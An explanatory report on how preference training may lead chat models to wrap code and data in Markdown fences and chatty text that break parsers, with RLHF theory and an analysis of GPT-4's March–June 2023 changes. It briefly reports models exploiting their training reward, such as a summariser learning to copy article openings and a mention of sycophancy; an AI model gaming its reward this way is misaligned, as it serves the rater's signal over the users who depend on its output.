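# How training a model to please human readers can make its code and data output less reliable

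## What goes wrong when a program reads a chat model's reply

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A chat model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained further to answer requests in conversation. People read many of these answers, but other programs process the rest. For example, a compiler takes the code, and an accounting system takes the invoice fields. If an answer opens with a greeting before the code, a person can ignore it, but a compiler will stop with an error.

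Companies train chat models partly on judgements of which of two answers reads better. This training may have given the models habits, such as opening with a friendly remark and closing with an explanation, that make their replies harder for software to use even when the code or data inside is correct. People often fail to distinguish whether a model can solve a task from whether a program can use its reply.

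### How developers make a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer a question. Developers then train it further in several stages. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on these later stages, Verma (2026) sorts them by what each one teaches. Supervised fine-tuning (also known as instruction tuning) teaches form by showing the model example requests with good answers. Preference training teaches taste. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks teaches judgment, using a program such as a unit test to grade the model's output.

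The classic method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations. Next, the tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Finally, developers train the chat model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the ranked pairs directly. In either method, another language model, called an LLM judge, can replace the human raters, which is cheaper at scale but may pass on the judge's biases. Neither method requires anyone to run the code in an answer.

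The order of the training stages varies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, puts stages with checkable rewards first and those with softer, judge-based rewards later, to limit how long the model trains on rewards it can exploit. Production systems also repeat the stages with new preference data and new reward models. This overlapping training makes it hard to trace any one habit of a finished chat model to a single stage.

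### A correct function that will not run

Software uses a chat model by sending it a prompt over the network and getting back a string of characters. Often a single line of code then hands the string to a parser, a program that reads text by fixed rules and rejects whatever breaks them. Pawar (2026) complains in *How to Get Reliable Structured Data Out of an LLM* that most tutorials end at that line, which works on the first ten test cases.

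Suppose the prompt is "Write a Python function is_leap(year) that returns True in leap years. Code only." The string that comes back is this:

    Here is the function you asked for:

    ```python
    def is_leap(year):
        return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
    ```

    You can test it with `is_leap(2024)`, which returns `True`.

The function is correct. The backticks belong to Markdown, a light markup that chat windows turn into formatted text. Under CommonMark, a detailed specification of Markdown, a line that starts with three or more backticks opens a code block. The word after the backticks typically names the programming language, and the block runs until a closing line with at least as many backticks. The chat window hides both of these lines, called fences, so a person sees a sentence, a box with two lines of Python, and another sentence. They copy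 what is in the box and have a working function.

The interpreter receives the raw characters of the reply, starting with the greeting. It can parse "Here is the" as a comparison between two variables named `Here` and `the`, because `is` is a Python keyword. The fourth word, "function", can't follow that comparison, so the interpreter stops with a syntax error. Deleting the greeting moves the error to the fence, because the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation says a backtick outside a string or comment is an error. Deleting the fences as well moves the error to "You can". Python parses a whole file before running any of it, so even that last sentence prevents the correct function above it from running.

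JSON, the usual format for passing data between programs, is stricter still. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON text as one value with optional whitespace on either side, and whitespace means exactly four characters: space, tab, line feed and carriage return. That leaves no room for a greeting or a fence. It leaves no room for comments either. Python ignores everything after a hash sign, but JSON has no comment syntax, so the helpful remark in this object is fatal:

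    {
      "name": "Ada",
      "age": 36  // in years
    }

The JSON standard lets a parser accept input that is not valid JSON, so the same object may parse in one library and fail in another.

### The classes of failure

The leap-year reply has two faults. It adds text around the payload (the code or data that the prompt asked for) and puts the payload in a code fence. Other departures from the requested format have different effects, which depend as much on the receiving program as on the reply.

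| What the reply contains | Python interpreter | Strict JSON parser |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting before the payload or a note after it | stops | stops |
| A code fence | stops | stops |
| A placeholder comment where code or data should be | usually carries on | stops |
| Curly quotation marks around a string | stops | stops |
| An extra or renamed field, or a renamed function | carries on | carries on |

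Newer models still add text around their code. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) tested open models on programming problems from the site LeetCode. Their replies often contained explanations and Markdown, so the study had to extract the code before submitting it.

Fences can break even when the program expects them. If a model wraps a whole Markdown document in a fence and the document contains fenced code, an inner fence can close the outer one early. Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, tested nine models for this, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both now old. In 38.0% of the valid replies in their main test, the content was right but the fence boundaries were wrong. A third of the prompts in that test told the model to wrap everything, as a stress test, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The prompts that left the choice to the model are closer to ordinary use. The models wrapped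 37% of their replies to those prompts, and 40% to 55% of the replies had faulty boundaries, depending on what the document had to contain.

A placeholder such as "# rest of the function unchanged" saves a human reader some scrolling, but Python skips comments and runs the file with the code missing. It reports an error only if the comment is all that remains of a function's body, because a body needs at least one statement. Three dots are worse, in a way. `...` is a legal Python value, so a function whose body contains nothing else runs without an error and returns `None`.

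Curly quotation marks look better on a page, but neither Python nor JSON accepts them as the start or end of a string. When a model puts code inside a JSON string, it must also escape the line breaks. Models sometimes escape them twice, so the program receives a backslash and the letter n instead of a new line. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports near-zero pass rates for such code unless the test software repairs it first.

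A reply can parse correctly and still cause problems later if its fields or names don't match the ones the program needs. Pawar's program, which turns résumés into editable data, uses a schema, a list of the required fields and their types. The schema had separate fields for start and end dates, but the model returned "2019 - Present" as one string. Function names in code can cause the same problem. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (2026) describes a small code model that defined `Add` where the test called `add`.

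When a reply has two faults, one can hide the other. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a program responded to each rejected reply by sending the model the error message and asking again. In 354 of 1,101 such messages, the error mentioned only the parse failure, although the data inside the code fence also violated the schema. The model therefore got no feedback about the schema violation until a later attempt. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 350 of the 354 cases, so this is weak evidence about the other eight models in the study.

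### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the parser, so the calling program can detect the error and retry or alert somebody. In a silent failure, the program accepts the reply and continues with the wrong code or data.

The surrounding software can turn the first kind of failure into the second. In *json.loads() fails on LLM responses wrapped in markdown code fences*, the developer bsbodden describes this happening in a memory server from the database company Redis. The JSON parser correctly rejected fenced replies. The function that called it tried three times, logged the error and returned an empty list, so the server stored memories with no topics attached.

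Developers usually handle fences with an extractor, code that finds the payload inside the reply. Extractors follow different rules. The one in *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025) takes the first code block, or the whole reply if there is no block. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the last block. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) prefers the first block with a Python label, then the first with any other label, then the entire reply, so its extractor never reports a parse failure.

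Suppose a user asks for a bug fix, and the reply quotes the faulty function before giving the corrected one. A program that extracts the first code block runs the faulty code. If the reply instead gives the right function and then a "simpler version" that skips the edge cases, a program that extracts the last block runs the worse version. Both blocks are valid Python, so neither mistake causes a syntax error. The repair that bsbodden suggests also takes only the first fenced block. Lenient JSON repair carries a similar risk. The pipeline in *GutenOCR* (2026) strips surrounding text, fills in missing commas, and treats any key containing "text" or "label" as the text field, which is sensible for scoring a document reader but would be guesswork in a payment system.

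A valid format doesn't prevent silent errors either. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, used constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given schema, and asked a small model to book a 30-minute meeting. Every field in the calendar entry was valid, but the meeting was 180 minutes long. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) measured the same effect in small models that turn orders into structured data. When one of them wrote JSON, 0.3% of its replies failed to parse and 14.9% parsed but were wrong. Replies in another format failed to parse more often, but fewer wrong orders went unnoticed.

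### Three rates

Three measurements are needed to assess format and correctness separately. The parse rate is the share of replies that the receiving program accepts as well formed. Task accuracy is the share whose content is right, whatever the format. The usable-output rate is the share that meet both conditions. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) uses the same measurements under slightly different names, and counts a correct answer inside a code fence as unusable.

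Suppose a team sends the same 100 prompts to an old model, to its replacement, and to the replacement with the format enforced (the numbers are invented):

| | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Parse rate | Task accuracy | Usable-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 78 | 2 | 17 | 3 | 95% | 80% | 78% |
| New model | 35 | 49 | 5 | 11 | 40% | 84% | 35% |
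| New model, format enforced | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The new model has higher task accuracy than the old one, but it has cut the team's usable output by more than half. This is a format regression, which means a fall in the parse rate or the usable-output rate after a model or service changes while the prompts stay the same. Enforcing the format raises the new model's parse rate to 100%, but it then makes 30 silent errors, compared with the old model's 17. The usable-output rate has to be counted separately, reply by reply, because it also depends on whether the replies that parse are the ones that are right. A model with a parse rate of 50% and a task accuracy of 50% could have a usable-output rate anywhere from zero to 50%.

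A parse rate is hard to interpret without knowing what text went into the parser. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports that, in one set of code samples, 0.04% of replies parsed when the parser received the whole reply, and 33.10% parsed when it received only the last fenced block. The first figure mostly reflects fences and surrounding text, while the second reflects broken code, since an extra closing bracket accounts for nearly all the remaining failures. A benchmark that extracts code before parsing will not detect a format regression, and one that never extracts it may count formatting problems as programming errors.

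### The causal question

The suspicion that preference training makes replies less usable became widely known through GPT-4, whose code replies ran without editing far less often in June 2023 than in March. Such a drop has several possible causes. OpenAI may have changed the instructions it adds to every prompt, or the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone can lead a model to add Markdown code fences. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), none of 6,368 programs from the base model contained a fence, while two fine-tuned versions learned to add them from their fine-tuning data.

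If the prompts and the parser stay the same, does training a supervised fine-tuned model towards answers that people prefer lower its parse rate or its usable-output rate, and by how much? If so, does training on checkable tasks repair the damage?

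## Theory: how a mild preference for readable answers becomes a fixed habit

Preference training can produce a model that fences nearly everything, even if raters like fenced code only slightly better than bare code. The reward model learns roughly how often raters favour one answer over another. The optimisation step then divides that preference by a small number and puts the result in an exponent, which can turn a slight preference into a strong one.

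### From comparisons to rewards

Suppose raters compare two replies, A and B, to the same prompt x. Most developers turn such choices into scores with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each reply a number, the reward r, and makes the chance that a rater prefers A depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

    P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

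    σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers collect the choices and use the formula in reverse, fitting a reward model whose score gaps make those choices as likely as possible.

This half of the process, in which the reward model learns raters' preferences, can be quite accurate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's reward models on comparisons held back from training. For models trained only on helpfulness ratings, the gap between two answers' scores closely predicted how often raters preferred the higher-scoring one. So if raters prefer one kind of answer 62% of the time, the reward model can learn a preference of that size.

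### From rewards to a habit

The next step trains the chat model to earn more reward. Researchers call the chat model a policy and write it as π(y|x), the probability that it writes reply y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this step, usually the supervised fine-tuned model.

If reward were the only goal, the best policy would write nothing but top-scoring replies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and show that plain reward maximisation leads to it unavoidably. Developers therefore charge the model for drifting. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method at OpenAI, maximised this quantity:

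    average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the replies that the new policy generates. It is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, π*, which Ziegler and colleagues used and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived in full:

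    π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The formula holds because writing the reward as β · log e^(r/β) and moving it inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the KL penalty in the second reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*.

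For any two replies Z(x) cancels. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write what remains as a sum, where the odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B:

    log(odds after) = log(odds before) + ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) / β

Switching from RLHF to DPO doesn't avoid this. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula to isolate r and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model, so both methods have the same optimum.

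### A fence that 62% of raters prefer

In an invented example, raters see the same Python function with and without a code fence, and they prefer the fenced version 62% of the time. The reward gap is log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. Before preference training, the model fences 10% of such replies, which is odds of one to nine.

With β = 0.1, the odds of a fence rise by a factor of e^4.9, about 134, and the 10% habit becomes a 94% habit. With β = 0.5 the odds rise only 2.7-fold, and the model ends up fencing 23% of its replies. The outcome depends heavily on β and on the starting rate:

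| β | Odds of a fence multiply by | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.6% | 23% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 134 | 57% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 0.05 | about 18,000 | 99.4% | 99.95% | 99.99% |

The model reproduces the raters' own split only in the top right of the table, where β = 1 and the two replies are equally likely before training. Developers usually choose much smaller values of β. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO. It also proves a formula for the two-reply case that doesn't involve rewards. Training makes each reply's probability proportional to the share of raters who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, times its reference probability. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so if 80% of raters prefer one of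 two replies that started equally likely, the optimal policy writes it 99.9999% of the time.

Something similar happened in one of the first real experiments. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, to summarise news articles, with β = 0.1. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy but said nothing about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Training raised the share of summaries that opened with the article's first three words from 10.4% to 77.6%. When they started from a supervised model instead, the share rose only from 9.4% to 16.6%. Nearly equal starting rates led to very different habits, so the table can't be read as a forecast.

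### Where the calculation is too neat

The odds formula compares two individual replies, but a model's tendency to fence is the combined probability of every fenced reply it might write, and those replies also differ in length, correctness and other ways. The example is exact only if each bare reply has a fenced counterpart that scores 0.49 higher and is as likely among fenced replies as the bare one is among bare replies.

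*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper is about a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs, but its central theorem applies to any measurable trait, including code fences. Under weak optimisation, a trait spreads if replies that have it score higher on average. Strong optimisation gives most of the weight to rare, extremely high-scoring replies, which can reverse that effect. If the very best-scoring answers to a coding prompt were bare, a small β could favour bare code even though the average fenced reply scores higher. The theorem also implies that training can amplify a trait only if the model already shows it. A model that fenced one reply in a million would reach only about one in 7,500 at β = 0.1.

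The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a variance of 1. If rescaling halved the reward gap in the fence example, the model would end up at 56% instead of 94%.

Training may also not reach the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this step, solves the problem only approximately. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the shortfall in a test with a known reward function. After two million training samples, the number used in their main experiments, the model was still well short of the best possible reward, though more training closed most of the gap.

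Bai and colleagues set the penalty extremely low, at 0.001. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds of a code fence by a number with more than 200 digits. They suspected that the penalty hardly mattered and might be unnecessary. The length of training presumably limited the drift in their runs.

Stopping training early is weak protection against this habit, though, because adding code fences requires little divergence from the original model. If nothing else about the replies changes, raising the fenced share from 10% to 94% requires about 1.9 units of KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 6 to 10 units for changing the style of a 24-token passage, and Bai and colleagues describe divergences under 100 as typical. Either amount leaves room for the model to learn fencing, but experiments would have to show whether training leads to that or to other changes that increase the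 reward more.

### How a chat habit reaches a program

In a chat window, a code fence is a matter of taste and does no harm. Three features of the ratings could lead the model to add fences to replies that software reads too.

Raters often judge rendered text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an open dataset from the chip company Nvidia, includes its rater guidelines. Under these guidelines, the rating tool should render Markdown, raters should prefer better formatting when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular format, and an explanation or introduction can count as a gain in clarity. Code fences help when Markdown is rendered. Without a fence, the two lines of the leap-year function run together, a Python comment can turn into a large heading, and `__name__` loses its underscores and becomes bold. A rater who prefers the fenced version of such code is correctly judging what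 is on the screen.

Under the same guidelines, instruction following ranks above everything else, and a request for JSON or a table counts as an instruction. That should protect a prompt that says "JSON only", but rendering hides the backticks, so a rater may be unable to tell that the tidier of two JSON replies is the one a parser would reject. This last step is conjecture, but it fits what Bai and colleagues saw in their data, where raters often preferred answers containing broken web links, even though clicking a link is much easier than running a program.

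The ratings also include few cases where a program reads the output. In 2022, this was because Bai and colleagues had almost no conversations about code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later Nvidia dataset, has 8,857 comparisons about code out of 40,476, rated by people who had worked as software engineers. Their instructions were to consider whether the code had enough comments to be readable and whether it followed an established style. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Comparisons about code are now plentiful, but they still come from people reading chats. The large AI companies' private data may differ.

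Training on conversation does affect programming. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them their usual preference training, which contained almost no code. Scores on HumanEval, a benchmark that runs the functions a model writes, fell for small models and rose modestly for large ones. The rise suggests that preference training doesn't always make code worse. However, HumanEval supplies the start of each function and the model only fills in the body, which is a narrower task than answering a bare request with nothing but code.

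The hardest problem is that the prompt often doesn't show who will read the reply. "Write a Python function is_leap(year)" could come from a student in a chat window or from a script that saves the answer to a file. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for information that affects which answer is better but that the reward model never receives. They prove that standard preference learning then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the alternatives. With only two alternatives, this is a majority vote.

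Suppose that nine out of ten senders of the leap-year prompt are people who read the answer in a chat window and prefer a fenced reply 69% of the time. The tenth is a script, which can never use a fenced reply. If the ratings represented all ten fairly, fenced replies would win 62% of the comparisons, as in the worked example. Training would then raise the share of fenced replies to 94% for every sender, including the script.

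A vote also doesn't account for how much each sender gains or loses. Suppose a code fence is worth one point to each of the nine chat readers and minus 20 points to the one script, because it makes the job fail. The fence wins the vote nine to one, despite a net loss of 11 points across the ten senders. Even counting the script as one vote in ten overstates its influence, since a program never fills in a rating form. The ratings reflect the failed job only if a rater thinks of it.

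### When the prompt says who is reading

Preference training can teach a model to use fences in some contexts and bare code in others, because the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as on the reply y. Suppose the prompt includes a note that the reply will go straight into a Python interpreter, and raters who understand this prefer bare code 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, training would then divide the odds of a fence by about 3.5 billion, through the same exponent that fixed the habit in chat.

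Bai and colleagues found a similar conflict between being helpful and refusing harmful requests. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, and uneven proportions were less of a problem for the larger ones. When they also added comparisons of summaries to the mixture, large reward models did as well on both tasks as models trained on either alone. By analogy, a reward model trained only on chat would probably misjudge replies meant for a parser, and a moderate number of suitable comparisons might correct it. None of these papers tested this on code fences.

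To collect such comparisons, researchers have to present each reply to raters as its recipient would receive it. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) does this for voice assistants by requiring raters to listen to the whole spoken exchange before they can see the survey. For code, the equivalent would be to show raters the raw characters and the interpreter's error message, or to replace the rater with the interpreter.

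Better coverage helps only where the prompt distinguishes the two readers. If a student and a script send identical text, the reward model has to give the same reply the same score for both, however many comparisons it was trained on. Somebody has to specify which reader it is, for example in the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every request. OpenAI has described a setting that separates interactive from programmatic use. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that can at least detect the problem. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and a wide range suggests that raters were using different criteria.

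Another group of proposals changes the training objective so that the model no longer exaggerates the raters' majority preference. *Diverse Preference Learning* separates the reward for variety from the pull towards the reference model, and *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) derives a penalty under which the model's choices match the raters' split. These methods suit questions on which people reasonably disagree, but they would do little to make output easier for a program to parse. With one natural choice of settings, the formula in *Diverse Preference Learning* gives a fencing rate of 57% in the example, so the script fails at random on more than half its calls. A model that always adds a fence is easier to work with, because the developer can write code that always removes it.

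### Markdown that was there before the raters

The habit could also begin before preference training. Web pages about programming are full of Markdown, and the people or models that write supervised examples may format their answers for a chat window. Supervised examples alone can produce the habit, as they did in the diffusion language models mentioned earlier.

If raters are indifferent to fences, the reward gap in the odds formula is zero, and the odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues stress this case because it is common in training on checkable tasks, where every correct answer earns the same reward. If the grader removes fences before it runs the code, fenced and bare solutions get the same score, and the theory does not predict that an inherited habit will fade.

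Preference data may be poorly suited to changing an inherited habit. The coding answers in *HelpSteer3-Preference* came from 17 existing models and typically contained both code blocks and explanations. If both replies in a pair use code fences, the rater's choice doesn't show whether fences are better. The reward model then has to infer a score for unfenced code from the few pairs that differ, or from unrelated features.

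A finished model that fences 94% of its code may have started at 10% and been trained with raters who slightly preferred fences, or it may have started at 94% and been trained with raters who didn't care. The formula adds the effects of the starting rate and the raters' preference, so the final rate alone can't show how much each contributed. Separating them requires measuring the same model on the same prompts just before and just after preference training.

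## Before-and-after observation: GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known comparison of this kind, gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time and both now obsolete. Only OpenAI knows everything it changed between the versions. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed the tests without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The programs themselves had probably become better, but most now came with extra text that stopped them from running. Many people took the drop to mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

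### Fifty easy problems

OpenAI lets developers request a snapshot, a dated version of a model, by name. Chen and colleagues requested the March and June snapshots of both models. For the programming test they used the 50 newest problems that LeetCode rated "easy". The earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, which lowered the risk that the models' training data included them.

Each prompt contained the problem, a Python template to fill in and the instruction "Generate the code only without any other text." Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, near its minimum, at 0.1. They kept the default system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message.

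They then sent every reply, unedited, to LeetCode's online judge, which runs submitted code against a set of tests. They called a reply "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. That name is a little misleading, because a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer would not count. In this report's terms, they measured the usable-output rate.

One problem asks whether a number is "fascinating", meaning that the number, its double and its triple, written one after another, contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. GPT-4 solved it in almost the same way in March and June, but in June it added a code fence around the program and a few more comments. The June reply had no greeting or closing explanation, so in a chat window it would have looked like exactly what the prompt asked for.

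GPT-4's replies also grew from about 401 to 496 characters on average. A pair of fences adds only about 14 characters, so most of the growth came from something else, perhaps the additional comments.

### From percentages to counts

The first version of the paper appeared on July 18, 2023. According to the changelog of *LLM Drifts*, the study's public repository, an expanded version with four more tasks followed on August 1. The expanded paper reports what happened when Chen and colleagues removed the non-code text from the replies and submitted the programs again. With 50 problems, each percentage converts to a whole number of replies:

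| Snapshot | Accepted as sent | Accepted with extra text removed | Right, but rejected because of extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-4, June | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 11 | 23 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 1 | 24 | 23 |

The last column is the strongest evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on comparing two samples. The judge rejected 30 of GPT-4's June replies as sent but accepted them without the extra text. Those 30 were 86% of the programs GPT-4 got right in June. GPT-3.5 was already losing about half of its correct programs this way in March, so its June update worsened an existing problem.

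The drops in the first column are too large to be sampling noise. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this wide if a model's two snapshots had the same underlying success rate. For GPT-4's drop from 26 to 5, that chance is about 1 in 100,000. For GPT-3.5's drop from 11 to 1, it is about 4 in 1,000.

The apparent improvement in GPT-4's programming, from 26 correct programs to 35, is less certain. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of replies were unrelated, but both snapshots faced the same problems. In a paired comparison, the improvement would be statistically significant at the 5% level if the June snapshot failed no more than four of the problems that the March snapshot had solved. GPT-3.5's change from 23 to 24 is too small to be evidence of improvement.

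Chen and colleagues report that 50% of GPT-4's programming results for unedited replies differed between March and June, as did 20% of GPT-3.5's. If "differed" means that the judge's verdict changed, as seems likely from the numbers, GPT-4 failed 23 problems in June that it had passed in March, and passed only two that it had failed. GPT-3.5 newly failed ten and newly passed none.

The study did not report repeat runs of the programming test on the same snapshot. It did report them for an opinion survey, in which two runs of GPT-3.5 disagreed on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June, compared with 27% between the two snapshots. Randomness on that scale could change the results for a few programs, but it could hardly account for 21.

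### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied soon after the first version of the paper appeared, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They distinguish a model's capabilities, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it actually does with a particular prompt. Capabilities come from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for every update. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, happens regularly and can change behaviour a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that Chen and colleagues' findings were all changes in behaviour and that none showed a loss of capability.

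They complained that in the programming test, Chen and colleagues checked whether a reply was a complete, valid program but not whether the code was correct. As they put it, "the newer model's attempt to be more helpful counted against it."

This criticism is partly right. The judge did check correctness by running tests, but a single pass rate can't show whether a rejected reply contained a bad program or a good one inside a code fence, so the 10% figure was misleading on its own. The results with extra text removed distinguish the two cases and support Narayanan and Kapoor, with no sign that either model lost programming ability.

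Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour and lost capability can have very similar effects on users, and that software built on a model may break when the model's behaviour shifts. A format regression is a change in behaviour, and it was a real problem for any developer whose software stopped working in June because of it, whether or not the model had lost capability. The disagreement was about what to call the problem and whether OpenAI had made its model less intelligent.

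The study's mathematics test shows that the distinction isn't always clear. Chen and colleagues first asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that every snapshot was equally bad at the task.

In the expanded paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. In March it recognised about 70% of the composites, which is inconsistent with giving the same answer every time. The two teams' results probably conflict because they chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, many of which are even or end in 5 and so are easy to spot.

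The June snapshot also stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four, the length of "[No]". Asking for steps had raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24 percentage points in March but made almost no difference in June. This change in behaviour led directly to wrong answers. The model may still have had the ability to answer correctly with a different prompt, but a program written in March would keep sending its original prompt unless the developer changed it.

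### Where the June model was easier to use

Another of the study's tests showed a large change in the opposite direction. It used a question-answering agent from LangChain, a popular framework for building software around language models. The agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one source. At each step, the model must give its next action in a fixed format, which the agent then parses.

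Chen and colleagues ran it on 7,405 questions. The share of final answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 1.2% (about 90 questions) with the March snapshot of GPT-4 to 37.8% (about 2,800) with the June snapshot. That increase is too large to be explained by sampling noise.

One question asked whether two politicians were Democrats or Republicans. In March, GPT-4 found that both were Democrats but wrote this as an ordinary sentence. The agent required a specific format, so it returned the error "Could not parse LLM Output". In June, GPT-4 answered "Democratic". GPT-3.5's score moved in the opposite direction, falling from 22.8% to 14.0%. On the same question, its June reply failed to parse, rather than its March reply.

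The paper gives parsing as only one explanation and doesn't count the parse failures. Exact matching also penalises a correct answer in a long sentence, and the average length of GPT-4's output in this test fell from 157 characters to 30. Still, GPT-4's score of 1.2% is hard to explain when the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 22.8%, unless most of GPT-4's replies were in a form the agent couldn't use.

The same update therefore made GPT-4 much less usable for one program and much more usable for another, so whether its output format got worse depends on which parser reads it.

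In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the abstracts of 200 research papers and asked it to answer a question about each with yes or no in square brackets. It followed the instruction in 199 of the 200 replies in March and in only one in June. The June replies still had the answer in brackets but consistently capitalized it, which the test counted as a failure. The change would have had little effect on a program that ignores case, but one that looks for the exact string "[yes]" would have stopped working almost completely.

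Chen and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that a general decline in following instructions lies behind many of these changes. On three simple instructions, such as adding a comma to each word, GPT-4's success rate changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points. When they combined two such instructions, it fell by 24 points for one pair and 9 for another. A general decline in following instructions also would not easily explain the LangChain result, where the June snapshot came much closer to the format the prompt required.

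### What OpenAI disclosed

None of this shows that preference training caused the code fences. Showing this would require knowing what OpenAI did to the model between the two snapshots, and OpenAI has said little about that.

OpenAI disclosed one change when it announced the June models in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). It had fine-tuned them for function calling, in which a developer describes a program's functions and the model returns JSON with the values to pass to one of them. So at least part of the new training was meant to produce output for software to read. This might help explain the improvement in the LangChain test, though the agent in that test used plain text, and Chen and colleagues didn't test function calling.

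OpenAI added a note on July 20, two days after the paper came out. The company wrote that most of its metrics had improved but that performance on some tasks might have got worse. It also wrote that it does not change a dated snapshot in ways that would affect its output. The post does not cover what raters preferred, how the reward model had changed or what the supervised examples looked like.

The 30 unusable replies could have come from preference training, new supervised examples or a change to the default instructions around each prompt.

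None of the 26 correct programs from March had extra text that stopped it from running, so the underlying rate was probably below 11%. By June the rate was 86%. Preference training could explain a jump of this size, since a slight preference for fences produced a similar one in the earlier worked example. Supervised fine-tuning could also produce it, so the size of the jump doesn't favour either explanation.

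The reply to the "fascinating" problem is only one example, and it raises the same difficulty. It left out everything a chat user would see as extra text and kept the one thing they wouldn't see. That is what one would expect if raters had judged rendered answers, but also if somebody had written training examples with the chat window in mind.

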